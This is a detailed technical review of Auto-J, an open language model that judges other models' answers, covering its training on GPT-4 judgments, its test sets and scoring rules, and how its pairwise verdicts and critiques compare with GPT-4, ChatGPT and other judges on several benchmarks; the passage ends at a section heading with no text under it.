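# How well Auto-J judges AI answers, compared with GPT-4, ChatGPT and other judges

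## What Auto-J is and how its authors tested it

Auto-J is an open language model that evaluates the answers of other language models. Junlong Li and five co-authors released it in October 2023 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Given a question and two answers, Auto-J picks the better one or declares a tie. Given a single answer, it writes a critique of the answer's shortcomings and then rates the answer from 1 to 10. A user can compare these ratings to choose the best of many answers. Auto-J counts as a generative judge because it writes out the reasons for its verdicts, whereas a scalar reward model gives an answer only a single number for quality.

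Judges like Auto-J exist because most chatbot requests, such as planning a holiday or writing a family email, have no reference answer to check against, and paying people to compare answers is slow. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong model could do the judging instead. When GPT-4 and a human expert both picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two humans.

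Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, objected to relying on GPT-4 because it was costly at scale and its results were hard to reproduce, since OpenAI could change the model behind the interface at any time. The project's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023), includes a sample record of one GPT-4 critique that lists a charge of 0.0473, presumably in dollars. At that price, critiquing all 7,424 answers in the largest of the team's own test sets would cost about $350.

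Open judges already existed, but each handled only one kind of evaluation. In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the open model LLaMA on about 300,000 comparisons written by GPT-3.5, all of them about answers to one set of synthetic instructions. The resulting model takes two answers and returns "1", "2" or "Tie" with a brief reason. Another open model, Shepherd, critiqued only single answers. Li and colleagues wanted one model that could compare pairs and critique single answers, give fuller explanations, and be trained on questions from real users.

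### Training on GPT-4's judgments

Auto-J is LLaMA-2-13B-chat, Meta's open chat model of 2023, trained further on judgments that GPT-4 wrote. To get these judgments, the authors first defined 58 kinds of request, which they call scenarios, and wrote 332 criteria for what makes a good answer. The scenarios include planning, code generation, song lyrics and a catch-all. The criteria for planning include feasibility and thoroughness.

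They then pooled several public datasets in which a person had already marked the better of two model answers, and built a classifier to sort the questions into scenarios. The classifier was right on 72.55% of its own test questions, so the sorting is approximate.

Next, GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair, with the criteria for that scenario in its instructions. Li and colleagues discarded every comparison in which GPT-4's verdict contradicted the human label, and stopped collecting for a scenario once it had 100 usable comparisons. This left 3,436. Planning and math reasoning reached the limit of 100, while code simplification had only one. Most of the pairs (2,801) come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors question two anonymous chatbots and vote for the answer they prefer. LMSYS, the group that runs the site, had published 33,000 of these conversations a few months earlier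 in *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023).

For Auto-J's other task, judging single answers, the authors took 960 answers from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4 write a critique and a rating for each by merging two drafts. They did not filter these using human opinion, because the Arena votes only show which of two answers a person preferred and include no ratings to compare with GPT-4's.

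Auto-J's input does not include the criteria. In early experiments the authors did include them, but the resulting models often just paraphrased them. The authors therefore left the criteria out and trained Auto-J to learn them indirectly, from judgments GPT-4 had written when given the criteria.

Another step deals with position bias, the tendency of a model to favor whichever answer comes first (or second). When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. GPT-3.5's stayed the same in 46.2%. Li and colleagues therefore included each training pair twice, the second time with the answers swapped and with "Response 1" and "Response 2" exchanged in the judgment. On the doubled data, a preference for the first position is wrong exactly as often as a preference for the second, so training rewards neither. They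 also duplicated the 960 critiques to keep the balance between the two tasks. PandaLM's makers had instead used swapping to filter their data, dropping any training pair on which GPT-3.5 changed its verdict. Swapping is still the most common remedy for position bias, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026).

This procedure trains Auto-J to imitate GPT-4's judgments in the cases where GPT-4 agreed with a person. Later papers describe the supervision in conflicting ways. *Self-Judge* (2024) calls Auto-J a distillation of GPT-4, and *JudgeBench* (2024) describes its training data as public preference datasets with GPT-4 judgments added. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) lists its annotation simply as "Human". Each description is partly right, because GPT-4 wrote the text of all the comparisons and people's votes decided which ones were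 kept.

The filter dropped pairs where GPT-4 and the human voter disagreed. This can remove GPT-4's mistakes but doesn't correct them, so Auto-J had no examples of the cases GPT-4 gets wrong. The remaining pairs are probably easier than average too. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were close in quality and nearly always when they were far apart, which suggests that filtering for agreement favors pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Auto-J also learned from GPT-4's critiques and ratings, which no human checked.

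### The three test sets

The authors built one test set for each job. The questions in Eval-R are a subset of those in Eval-C, which are a subset of those in Eval-P.

| Test set | Contents | Task for the judge | Who decides how well it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eval-P | 1,392 pairs of answers | Pick the better answer or declare a tie | Human preference labels |
| Eval-C | 232 single answers | Write a critique | GPT-4 and, separately, four graduate students |
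| Eval-R | 116 questions, each with 32 answers from each of two models | Rate every answer | GPT-4 |

Eval-P has 24 pairs for each of the 58 scenarios. By the human labels, the first answer wins in 520 pairs, loses in 499 and ties in 373. For most scenarios, the pairs and their human votes came from the same public datasets as the training data, but the authors skipped any pair they had used in training. Where a scenario had fewer than 24 labeled pairs, they took questions from shared ChatGPT conversations or a list they had brainstormed, generated two answers with randomly chosen models and labeled the pairs by hand.

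For Eval-C, the authors took four of the 24 pairs in each scenario and kept the answer that people liked less, so that there would be something to criticise. There is no single correct critique, so graders compare two critiques of the same answer, one by Auto-J and one by a competitor, and say which is better. Eval-R uses two of those four questions per scenario. Two smaller open models, LLaMA-2-chat-7B and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, each wrote 32 answers to every question. The judge being tested rates these answers, and GPT-4 then grades the answer that the judge rated highest.

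Each test relies less on human judgments than the one before, and Eval-R uses none. This matters because Auto-J learned its ratings from GPT-4. A good result on Eval-R shows that Auto-J's preferences are close to GPT-4's, but it is weaker evidence that people would share them.

Eval-P is also weak as a test because its pairs come from the same kind of data that Auto-J trained on. The test and training data draw on largely the same datasets, and the same classifier sorted both into scenarios. Huang and colleagues note that developers of fine-tuned judges had mostly tested them on sets built like their training data. Li and colleagues did retrain Auto-J twice with some scenarios held out, and its agreement with people on those scenarios fell by only one to three percentage points. This is decent evidence that Auto-J can handle a new kind of request, but the held-out questions still came from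 the same sources. At least the sampling of Eval-P did not favor GPT-4, since Li and colleagues did not filter the pairs for GPT-4's agreement.

The competitors were all models of 2023. ChatGPT (the June version, GPT-3.5-turbo-0613) took all three tests, as did three open models of Auto-J's size: Vicuna-13B-v1.5, WizardLM-13B-v1.2 and LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, which is Auto-J's own base model without the extra training. GPT-4 (GPT-4-0613) competed on Eval-P and Eval-C, and on Eval-C it was also one of the graders. Claude-2 and the larger LLaMA-2-Chat-70B appeared only on Eval-P. The authors added four specialised evaluators where they fitted:

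- PandaLM, on Eval-P
- SelFee, a critique model, on Eval-C
- SteamSHP, a preference model, on Eval-P and Eval-R
- Open-Assistant's scalar reward model, on Eval-R

GPT-4 was at a disadvantage on Eval-P because it had less guidance there than when it generated Auto-J's training data. On Eval-P, it was given a generic instruction to act as an impartial judge and consider factors such as helpfulness and accuracy. When it generated the training data, its prompt included criteria for the specific scenario, and for exam-type questions it first produced its own answer.

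### What an agreement score means

On Eval-P, each judge compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order. The main measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders and that verdict matches the human label. The consistency rate also counts pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict twice but disagrees with the human label, so it is never lower than the agreement rate.

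Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Answer A gives step-by-step instructions, answer B only advises washing the shirt, and the human label favors A. The judge compares the answers twice, first with A in first place and then with B in first place. The pair counts as an agreement only if the judge picks A both times, by answering "Response 1" and then "Response 2". If it answers "Response 1" both times, it has switched to B, and the pair doesn't count even though the first choice was right. Answering "Tie" the second time would also count as a failure. If the judge picked B in both orders, the pair would count toward its consistency rate but not its agreement rate.

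This strict rule puts the scores on an unfamiliar scale. A judge that guesses at random among the three verdicts has a one-in-three chance of matching the label in each order, so it scores about 11% (1/3 × 1/3). A judge that always prefers the first answer scores zero. One that always answers "tie" is perfectly consistent and gets 373 of the 1,392 pairs right, or 26.8%. I think 26.8% is a more useful floor than 11%, because any judge worth running should beat a constant reply.

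These scores can't be compared with scores calculated under other rules. Zheng and colleagues count a verdict as a tie if it changes when the two answers are swapped, so a judge that always prefers the first answer would score 26.8% on Eval-P under their rule instead of zero.

A score of 100% is not a realistic target, because people disagree with each other. On the first-turn questions of MT-bench, Zheng and colleagues' test, two human judges gave the same verdict 63% of the time with ties included. The comparison with Eval-P is loose, because the questions differ and the humans didn't have to judge each pair in both orders, but it suggests that a score in the sixties would be near the human level.

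A judge that never answers "tie" gets all 373 tied pairs wrong, so it can score at most 73.2%. This is a concern for Auto-J because only 246 of its 3,436 training pairs (7%) are ties, compared with 27% of Eval-P. The filter may be part of the reason, since a tied pair stayed in the training data only if GPT-4 also called it a tie. If Auto-J declared ties on Eval-P as rarely as they occur in its training data, it could score at most about 80%.

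## Choosing the better of two answers

On Eval-P, Li and colleagues found that Auto-J agreed with the human label on 54.8% of pairs, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4 and no more than 46% for any other judge. The table gives the ICLR paper's figures for the main competitors and for Auto-J's base model. The last column divides agreement by consistency to give the share of a judge's stable verdicts that match the human label.

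| Judge | Agreement (%) | Consistency (%) | Stable verdicts that match people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.9 | 85.9 | 72 |
| Auto-J | 54.8 | 83.4 | 66 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-70B | 45.9 | 69.9 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | 42.7 | 62.5 | 68 |
| Claude-2 | 42.4 | 63.1 | 67 |
| PandaLM | 38.9 | 66.8 | 58 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B (base model) | 29.0 | 47.8 | 61 |

With 1,392 pairs, each agreement rate has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. Auto-J's leads of 12.1 points over ChatGPT and 8.9 over LLaMA-2-Chat-70B, a model five times its size, are too large to be due to chance.

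### Where the lead comes from

When ChatGPT gives the same verdict in both orders, that verdict matches the human label 68% of the time, compared with 66% for Auto-J. Auto-J's 12-point lead over ChatGPT therefore comes from its consistency when the answers are swapped. Auto-J gave the same verdict in both orders on about 1,161 pairs, and ChatGPT did so on 870. If ChatGPT had been as consistent as Auto-J and its verdicts had still matched the human label 68% of the time, it would have scored about 57%, slightly more than Auto-J.

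Stability also accounts for most of Auto-J's gain over its base model, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. The base model matched people on 61% of its stable verdicts, but fewer than half of its verdicts were stable. Making its verdicts as stable as Auto-J's would by itself have raised its agreement with people from 29.0% to about 51%. This fits Auto-J's training, which included every pair in both orders. GPT-4 and Auto-J are almost equally stable, and GPT-4 leads because its stable verdicts match people's more often.

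A weakness of the division is that each judge is stable on a different set of pairs. Judges are probably least stable when two answers are close in quality, so the 870 pairs on which ChatGPT was stable may be easier on average than Auto-J's 1,161. In that case, Auto-J's 66% was on harder pairs, and it may be somewhat better than ChatGPT at telling good answers from bad. Comparing the two only on pairs where both are stable would show whether it is.

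PandaLM's verdicts are less stable than Auto-J's but a little more stable than ChatGPT's. Its stable verdicts match people's less often than those of any other judge in the test.

### Different kinds of request

Li and colleagues sort the 58 scenarios into eight groups and write that Auto-J has a significantly higher agreement rate than every judge except GPT-4 in each group. This is nearly right, but ChatGPT is ahead by one pair on exam questions (29 of 72 against Auto-J's 28). Auto-J also leads LLaMA-2-Chat-70B by only seven pairs in each of two other groups, creative writing (216 pairs) and functional writing such as job applications and news articles (240 pairs), which is too few to call significant. Its clearest win is on code, with 59.2% against 41.7% for the runner-up, Claude-2.

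Even that win differs between versions of the paper. In the preprint of December 2023, Li and colleagues gave Auto-J almost the same total, 55.0%, but only 47.5% on code, which cuts the lead over Claude-2 to five points. The preprint scores were higher for creative writing (59.7% against 54.6%) and functional writing (61.7% against 57.1%). ChatGPT's group scores are almost identical in both versions, so regrouping the questions can't be the only cause. Li and colleagues mention in their repository that they slightly changed the code that extracts verdicts from the judges' text. That might explain a few pairs, but hardly a shift of 14 out of 120 on code while the total changes by only two pairs. The totals look solid, but differences in the group scores are best ignored unless they are very large.

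Agreement fell slightly when Li and colleagues left some scenarios out of the training data, but the drops may be just noise. When they left out one scenario from each of the eight groups, agreement fell by two pairs in 192 on those scenarios and by about as much on the rest. When they left out a whole group of 11 scenarios, including translation, ranking and keyword extraction, agreement fell by seven pairs in 264 on that group and did not change on the other scenarios.

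### Whether the written reasons help

Auto-J describes the differences between two answers before it gives a verdict, but this doesn't seem to make the verdict more accurate. Li and colleagues trained another model on the same pairs to give only the verdict, and it scored 55.0%. They conclude that Auto-J loses no accuracy by explaining its verdicts. It doesn't seem to gain any either, so the explanations' value depends on a person reading them.

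An example from the paper suggests that Auto-J's explanations need careful reading. A user wants an email telling the family about flights for Thanksgiving, and the human label favors the second of two drafts. Auto-J also picks the second draft, and gives the sound reason that it asks about plans for meals and activities. But Auto-J also counts the arrival and departure dates in that draft's favor, though both drafts include them.

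Scalar reward models, which give no reasons, come close to Auto-J on Eval-P. In November 2024, the leaderboard in Li and colleagues' repository listed four of them with agreement rates between 51.1% and 54.3%, compared with 55.0% for Auto-J. These models score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect them and one run is enough.

The comparison somewhat favors the scalar models. They need a threshold below which a difference in scores counts as a tie, and Li and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.01 and kept the best one for each model, apparently using Eval-P itself. Auto-J had no such tuning. Still, a scalar model that Li and colleagues trained on Auto-J's pairs reached 54.5%, and a bilingual version of Auto-J with only 6 billion parameters got 53.5% in English. Neither Auto-J's explanations nor its 13 billion parameters seem to matter much to its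 score.

### Tests by other researchers

Eval-P resembles Auto-J's training data, so other people's test sets are better evidence of how well Auto-J judges in general. Huang and colleagues ran four trained judges on one another's test sets. One of them, JudgeLM, is an open model trained on GPT-4's verdicts. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) compared Auto-J with their own open judge. In the table, the scores on PandaLM's and JudgeLM's sets come from Huang's team and the rest from Kim's. GPT-4-1106 is the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

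| Test set | Source of the labels | Auto-J (%) | ChatGPT (%) | GPT-4-1106 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM's test set | People | 72.2 | 64.4 | 75.8 |
| JudgeLM's test set | GPT-4 | 77.8 | 72.6 | 84.2 |
| Preference Bench | Proprietary models | 81.4 | 75.1 | 85.5 |
| HHH Alignment (helpful, honest, harmless) | People | 75.6 | 76.5 | 91.0 |
| MT-bench, tied pairs left out | People | 69.1 | 69.4 | 79.9 |

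PandaLM's test set is the best evidence in Auto-J's favor, because people labeled it and it was built for PandaLM, not Auto-J. Auto-J judged about 32 more of its 999 pairs correctly than PandaLM, which scored 69.0%. On HHH Alignment and MT-bench, Auto-J and ChatGPT are level. Auto-J therefore leads ChatGPT on only some of the datasets, while GPT-4 leads both on all of them. When Huang and colleagues reran Eval-P, Auto-J scored 53.6%, ChatGPT 42.7% and GPT-4-1106 56.9%. The original result holds up, though Auto-J is closer to this newer GPT-4 than it was to the earlier one.

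Kim and colleagues also ran Eval-P, and their results show how much the scores depend on the scoring rule. They dropped the 373 tied pairs and had each judge pick a winner. Auto-J scored 76.6%, ChatGPT 72.1% and GPT-4-1106 83.1%. Auto-J's score is 22 points higher than in the original paper for the same model, and its lead over ChatGPT shrinks from 12 points to 4.5. Leaving out the ties raises every judge's score. Kim's team also seems to have presented each pair in only one order, in which case instability lowered ChatGPT's score less.

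A later test restored the ties and used a different procedure. The judge rated each answer separately, equal ratings counted as a tie, and a direct comparison settled the remaining pairs. ChatGPT now scored 46.0%, ahead of Auto-J's 43.5%, and GPT-4-1106 scored 52.8%.

Auto-J's ratings are a poor way to choose between two answers. When Kim and colleagues took the answer with the higher rating, Auto-J agreed with people on 47.4% of the untied pairs, compared with 76.6% when it saw both answers together. They also checked whether a judge that prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A. Auto-J did 89.7% of the time, between ChatGPT (84.4%) and GPT-4-1106 (95.7%).

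### Is Auto-J only a narrow classifier?

Huang and colleagues argue that training a language model as a judge turns it into a classifier that fits its training data and loses its general abilities. In their main experiment, they trained three new models on the training data of each of the four judges: Vicuna-7B writing its verdict as text, Vicuna-7B with a simple classification layer in place of text output, and DeBERTa, a text classifier about 20 times smaller. The three scored 72.4%, 70.9% and 72.3% on PandaLM's test set, and were within about a point of each other on JudgeLM's. The ability to write text added almost nothing, which agrees with the result of the verdict-only version of Auto-J.

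The exception was Eval-P, where the two Vicuna models got 47.6% and 46.8% but DeBERTa got only 31.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that many of the pairs were too long for DeBERTa, which can read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time.

This shows that a classifier can often choose the better answer, but not that Auto-J is a narrow classifier. Auto-J beat ChatGPT on PandaLM's and JudgeLM's sets without having trained on either, which is evidence against its being narrow.

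Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered accuracy on PandaLM's set for both Auto-J (from 72.2% to 68.4%) and GPT-4-1106 (from 75.8% to 64.9%). Huang and colleagues take drops like Auto-J's as a sign that trained judges can no longer benefit from better prompts, but this evidence is weak because GPT-4-1106, a general-purpose model, dropped further.

The claim is better supported when the format of the task changes. Auto-J was trained only on the first turn of each conversation. On MT-bench conversations with several turns, Huang and colleagues measured 51.7% for Auto-J, 55.2% for PandaLM and 66.9% for GPT-4-1106.

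### Polished but wrong answers

Auto-J does worst on LLMBar, a public test set in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other doesn't. Huang and colleagues found that Auto-J picked the right answer in 70.0% of its ordinary pairs, and GPT-4-1106 in 93.5%. LLMBar also has four adversarial sets, in which the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. Auto-J scored between 20.9% and 46.8% on these, and GPT-4-1106 between 64.2% and 76.6%. On three of the four sets, Auto-J picked the right answer less than a quarter of the time.

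A score that far below 50% suggests that Auto-J tends to choose the wrong answer when that answer is more polished on the surface. PandaLM and JudgeLM had the same problem. Auto-J's filtered training data is a plausible cause. In most of those pairs, the better answer probably looked better too, so Auto-J had few chances to learn to tell quality from polish.

*JudgeBench* tests judges on pairs of answers whose style gives almost no clue to which is correct. Each of its 350 pairs has one correct and one subtly wrong answer to a hard question about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code. GPT-4o wrote both answers, and the correct and wrong ones are almost equally long on average. Auto-J scored 36.6% and PandaLM 13.1%. GPT-4o scored between 50.9% and 56.6%, depending on the prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 80.9% at its highest effort setting.

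The scoring rule here is slightly more lenient than on Eval-P. Each judge compares the pair in both orders and gets credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. The paper treats 50% as the level of random guessing, but a judge that guesses independently in each order would score only 25%. Auto-J scores slightly above that.

An appendix attributes the trained judges' poor results to truncated answers, ties or unusable verdicts, and verdicts that change with the order of the answers. The first two reasons apply to PandaLM, which can read only 2,048 tokens and declared a tie in 479 of 700 verdicts. They don't explain Auto-J's score, since it declared 33 ties and always gave a usable verdict. Auto-J's problem was that its verdict changed with the order on 43.7% of pairs, compared with 16.6% on Eval-P. Where it was consistent, it was right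 at most 65% of the time.

So the stability that put Auto-J ahead of ChatGPT on Eval-P did not carry over to hard pairs. Auto-J also chose the second answer 378 times and the first 289 times, although training on both answer orders should have prevented this bias.

Training a model as a judge can raise its score. Skywork's 2024 judge, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, scored 53.4%, while the original model scored 40.9%. *JudgeBench* also found that models judge these answers about as well as they solve the problems. GPT-4o, for example, solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the answer pairs correctly. A judge built on a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023 probably couldn't solve many of the problems.

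Prompting can also help a stronger model. In *RTLC*, Morandi (2026) raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the same pairs from 64.6% to 78.6% by having it explain the topic as if to a beginner, draft ten verdicts and then criticise them to reach a final one. These scores seem to come from showing each pair in only one order, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

General models have also roughly caught up with Auto-J on easier pairs. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites Auto-J but doesn't test it; the older judges in its experiments are PandaLM and JudgeLM. On PandaLM's test set, the paper's own 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with people 76.8% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a general model with no special training as a judge, reached 70.1%, about two points below Huang's figure for Auto-J. The comparison is rough because PandaLM's own score differs by three points between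 the two papers.

### Running a comparison

It is better to run Auto-J on each pair of answers in both orders, because a single run doesn't show which verdicts would change if the answers were swapped. A sixth of verdicts changed on Eval-P, and more than two fifths on *JudgeBench*. A changed verdict also identifies a pair that a person or a stronger model needs to judge.

Huang and colleagues tested a related division of work, in which GPT-4-1106 judged the half of the pairs on which Auto-J was less confident. They estimated Auto-J's confidence by comparing the probabilities that it and its base model gave to each word of its judgment. The combination scored 57.7% on Eval-P, against 56.9% for GPT-4-1106 alone, with about half as many GPT-4 calls.

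The user should also decide before the run how to count ties and verdicts that change when the order of the answers is swapped. Zheng and colleagues count a changed verdict as a tie. Under that rule, Auto-J would score about 59% and ChatGPT about 53%, roughly halving the gap between them, if true ties are as common among those pairs as in Eval-P as a whole. For picking one answer to show to a reader, it makes sense to force a choice and leave tied pairs out of the score. For comparing two systems, ties are part of the result, and counting changed verdicts as ties keeps the order of the answers from deciding the winner.

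## Writing critiques of a single answer

Li and colleagues report that Auto-J beat GPT-4 on only one task, writing critiques of single answers. People preferred Auto-J's critiques slightly more often, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. A later study found that about a quarter of the claims in Auto-J's critiques are false.

### Merging two critiques into one

In early experiments, GPT-4 wrote worse critiques of single answers when its instructions included the criteria for the scenario, because it stuck too closely to them. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 critique each training answer twice, once with the criteria and once without. In a third call, GPT-4 merged the two critiques and added a rating.

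In the paper's example, a user asks for a five-day trip plan for France, and the answer covers only four days. Without the criteria, GPT-4 pointed out that the fifth day is missing and that the journey from Paris to the Côte d'Azur on day four leaves little time for the activities there. With the criteria, it noticed the missing day but not the problem with the Côte d'Azur. It also complained that the plan had no timetable, too many sights in a day, few original ideas and no budget. The merged critique includes all of these points, but some of them are padding. The user never asked for a budget or for unusual sights, and these complaints probably come from the planning criteria, which mention both budget and creativity.

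Merging critiques could let Auto-J beat GPT-4 even if Auto-J is worse at analyzing answers. Auto-J learned to write merged critiques in one pass, and the test compared these with critiques that GPT-4 wrote in a single call.

The instructions also favored Auto-J. For the training drafts, GPT-4 had to describe only shortcomings and quote details from the answer. In the test, GPT-4 got the short prompt that Auto-J uses, which asks for "critiques" and a rating but doesn't mention shortcomings or quotations. Using GPT-4 with the full three-call procedure would have been a fairer comparison, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

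### Results on Eval-C

Eval-C has 232 answers, most of them the weaker of a pair. For each answer, GPT-4 and the four graduate students separately compared Auto-J's critique with a competitor's. They followed the same instructions, which listed correctness, comprehensiveness and how specific the critique was to the question. The table shows Auto-J's wins, ties and losses.

| Auto-J against | Students' verdicts: win / tie / loss (%) | GPT-4's verdicts: win / tie / loss (%) |
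|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.1 / 17.7 / 36.2 | 54.3 / 0.9 / 44.8 |
| ChatGPT | 50.4 / 31.0 / 18.5 | 73.7 / 2.2 / 24.1 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B (base model) | 49.1 / 34.5 / 16.4 | 84.5 / 0.9 / 14.7 |
| WizardLM-13B | 56.0 / 31.9 / 12.1 | 80.6 / 3.0 / 16.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 69.0 / 20.7 / 10.3 | 77.6 / 0.4 / 22.0 |
| SelFee | 78.4 / 12.1 / 9.5 | 94.0 / 0.4 / 5.6 |

Auto-J's critiques are clearly better than ChatGPT's on this test. The students preferred Auto-J's 117 times and ChatGPT's 43 times. The training also helped, since Auto-J beat its base model 114 to 38.

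Auto-J's critiques still beat ChatGPT's on kinds of request that Auto-J has not seen in training. When Li and colleagues retrained Auto-J without the group of scenarios that includes translation and ranking, it won 38 of 44 comparisons on that group, with GPT-4 as the grader. The model trained on all scenarios had won 35.

GPT-4 hardly ever called a tie, while the students often did. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 pays less attention to the content of Auto-J's critiques because they are clearer and better structured, whereas people read more attentively. If so, GPT-4 should favor Auto-J more than the students do. It does when Auto-J is compared with ChatGPT. If a tie counts as half a win, Auto-J scores 75% with GPT-4 as the grader and 66% with the students. But against GPT-4's own critiques, Auto-J scores 55% with either grader.

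Another possibility is that GPT-4 favors its own style of critique, which Auto-J learned from it. That would help Auto-J against ChatGPT but not against GPT-4. It doesn't explain why GPT-4 and the students also agree about Vicuna, against which Auto-J scores 78% when GPT-4 grades and 79% when the students do.

### Is the lead over GPT-4 significant?

Li and colleagues describe Auto-J's lead over every competitor, including GPT-4, as significant. A sign test can check this by leaving out the ties and calculating how often a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided as the one observed.

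The students preferred Auto-J's critique 107 times and GPT-4's 84 times, a total of 191 verdicts. If each verdict were a coin toss, Auto-J would win 95.5 on average, with a standard deviation of √191 / 2, or about 6.9. Its 107 wins are (107 − 95.5) / 6.9 ≈ 1.7 standard deviations above that average. The probability of a gap at least this large in either direction is about 0.10, twice the usual limit of 0.05. GPT-4's own verdicts (126 to 104) give a probability of about 0.15. Both results favour Auto-J, but neither is statistically significant. In the comparison with ChatGPT, by the same test, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

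The leaderboard in Li and colleagues' repository seems to show a larger lead. GPT-4 compares each model's critiques with ChatGPT's, and Auto-J's win 73.7% of the time, while GPT-4's own win 58.2%. But the 6-billion-parameter bilingual version of Auto-J also beats GPT-4, at 65.5% in English, and such a small model is unlikely to understand answers better than GPT-4 does. Both versions of Auto-J probably benefit from having learned to write long lists of shortcomings, while GPT-4 had only the short prompt.

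### Which requests Auto-J handles well

The students' verdicts vary much more between kinds of request than the overall result suggests. The table shows how Auto-J did against GPT-4 in each of the eight groups.

| Kind of request | Students' verdicts: win / tie / loss | GPT-4's verdicts: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| General communication | 35 / 3 / 10 | 28 / 0 / 20 |
| Functional writing | 27 / 6 / 7 | 17 / 1 / 22 |
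| Rewriting | 12 / 3 / 5 | 12 / 0 / 8 |
| Summarization | 6 / 2 / 4 | 8 / 0 / 4 |
| Code | 6 / 5 / 9 | 12 / 0 / 8 |
| Creative writing | 11 / 9 / 16 | 23 / 0 / 13 |
| Exam questions | 2 / 2 / 8 | 3 / 0 / 9 |
| Language-processing tasks | 8 / 11 / 25 | 23 / 1 / 20 |

All of Auto-J's lead comes from functional writing and general communication, which includes advice and explanations. In these two groups the students preferred Auto-J by 62 to 17, while in the other six they preferred GPT-4 by 67 to 45. Every scenario supplies four answers, so the overall winner depends partly on how many scenarios each group contains.

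Auto-J did worst on language-processing tasks, such as translation and keyword extraction, and on exam questions. The exam result rests on only ten decided verdicts, but the gap on language-processing tasks is too large to be due to chance. Answers to both kinds of request can be plainly wrong, and a critic has to find the error. Almost any answer to a request for advice could be fuller, so a critique that lists many possible additions is often reasonable. Creative writing doesn't fit this pattern, since the students preferred GPT-4's critiques there too.

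GPT-4's totals are similar to the students', but it is a poor substitute for them on individual types of task. It preferred its own critiques on functional writing, where the students strongly preferred Auto-J's, and it slightly preferred Auto-J's on language-processing tasks, where the students strongly preferred GPT-4's.

### A critique that contradicts itself

In one of the paper's examples, a critique wins despite being partly wrong. A user asks for the best way to grill salmon. The AI's answer is to cook it over medium-high heat for 5 to 7 minutes, until the fish flakes easily with a fork, then flip it and cook it for another 3 to 4 minutes.

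Auto-J lists the lack of "specific temperatures or cooking times" as a main shortcoming, but its next sentence quotes both cooking times and calls them vague. It also criticizes the answer for having no detailed information on how to tell when the fish is cooked, although the answer mentions the fork test. The criticism about temperature is fair, since "medium-high heat" is not a specific temperature.

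GPT-4's critique is about 75 words, and Auto-J's is about 280. GPT-4's critique correctly notes that the answer includes cooking times and a way to tell when the salmon is done, and it suggests adding advice on choosing the fish and on side dishes. The human verdict still favored Auto-J's critique. Li and colleagues praise that critique for taking more account of the user being a novice cook, but the user never mentions being one.

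Auto-J also criticizes the answer for not citing credible sources, though few people would expect citations in a reply about grilling fish. This probably comes from the training critiques, since one of the basic criteria given to GPT-4 encourages "professional information" and lists citations as an example.

### Checking each claim

A preference between two critiques doesn't reveal how many of their claims are true. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, measured this with a method called MetaCritique. GPT-4 first writes its own answer to the question and its own critique of the answer under review, to serve as references. It then splits each critique into single claims and checks them in two ways:

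- Precision is the share of the critique's claims that are true.
- Recall is the share of the claims in GPT-4's reference critique that the tested critique also makes.

In the salmon example, the criticism "the answer gives no cooking times" would lower Auto-J's precision, but "the answer doesn't say which type of salmon to buy" would count as true. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. The tests used flawed answers to questions that involve reasoning, factual knowledge, entailment (whether one statement follows from another) or summarization.

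| Critic | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 76.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8 | 64.3 | 68.7 |
| UltraCM (another open critic) | 73.6 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
| People | 83.2 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| SelFee | 69.6 | 51.1 | 54.2 |

Auto-J has the highest F1 score because it covers the most points. But almost a quarter of the claims in its critiques are false, compared with about a fifth for GPT-3.5 and a sixth for people. Model-written critiques in the study's dataset contained about eight claims on average, so an Auto-J critique of that length would include about two false ones. Critiques written by people contained only about three, which helps explain their low recall.

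Precision is more informative than recall here. Recall measures how well a critique matches one by GPT-4, and Auto-J has an advantage because it learned to write critiques from GPT-4. Four of Auto-J's six authors also worked on MetaCritique, but Sun and colleagues still report Auto-J's weakness and conclude that research on open critics should pay more attention to factual errors.

GPT-4 is fairly reliable at checking the claims. Its verdicts on whether they were true matched the human labels 88% to 89% of the time, about as often as another human checker's did. But a true claim can still be trivial. For example, MetaCritique would give Auto-J full credit for pointing out that the salmon answer cites no sources.

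### A harder test, including correct answers

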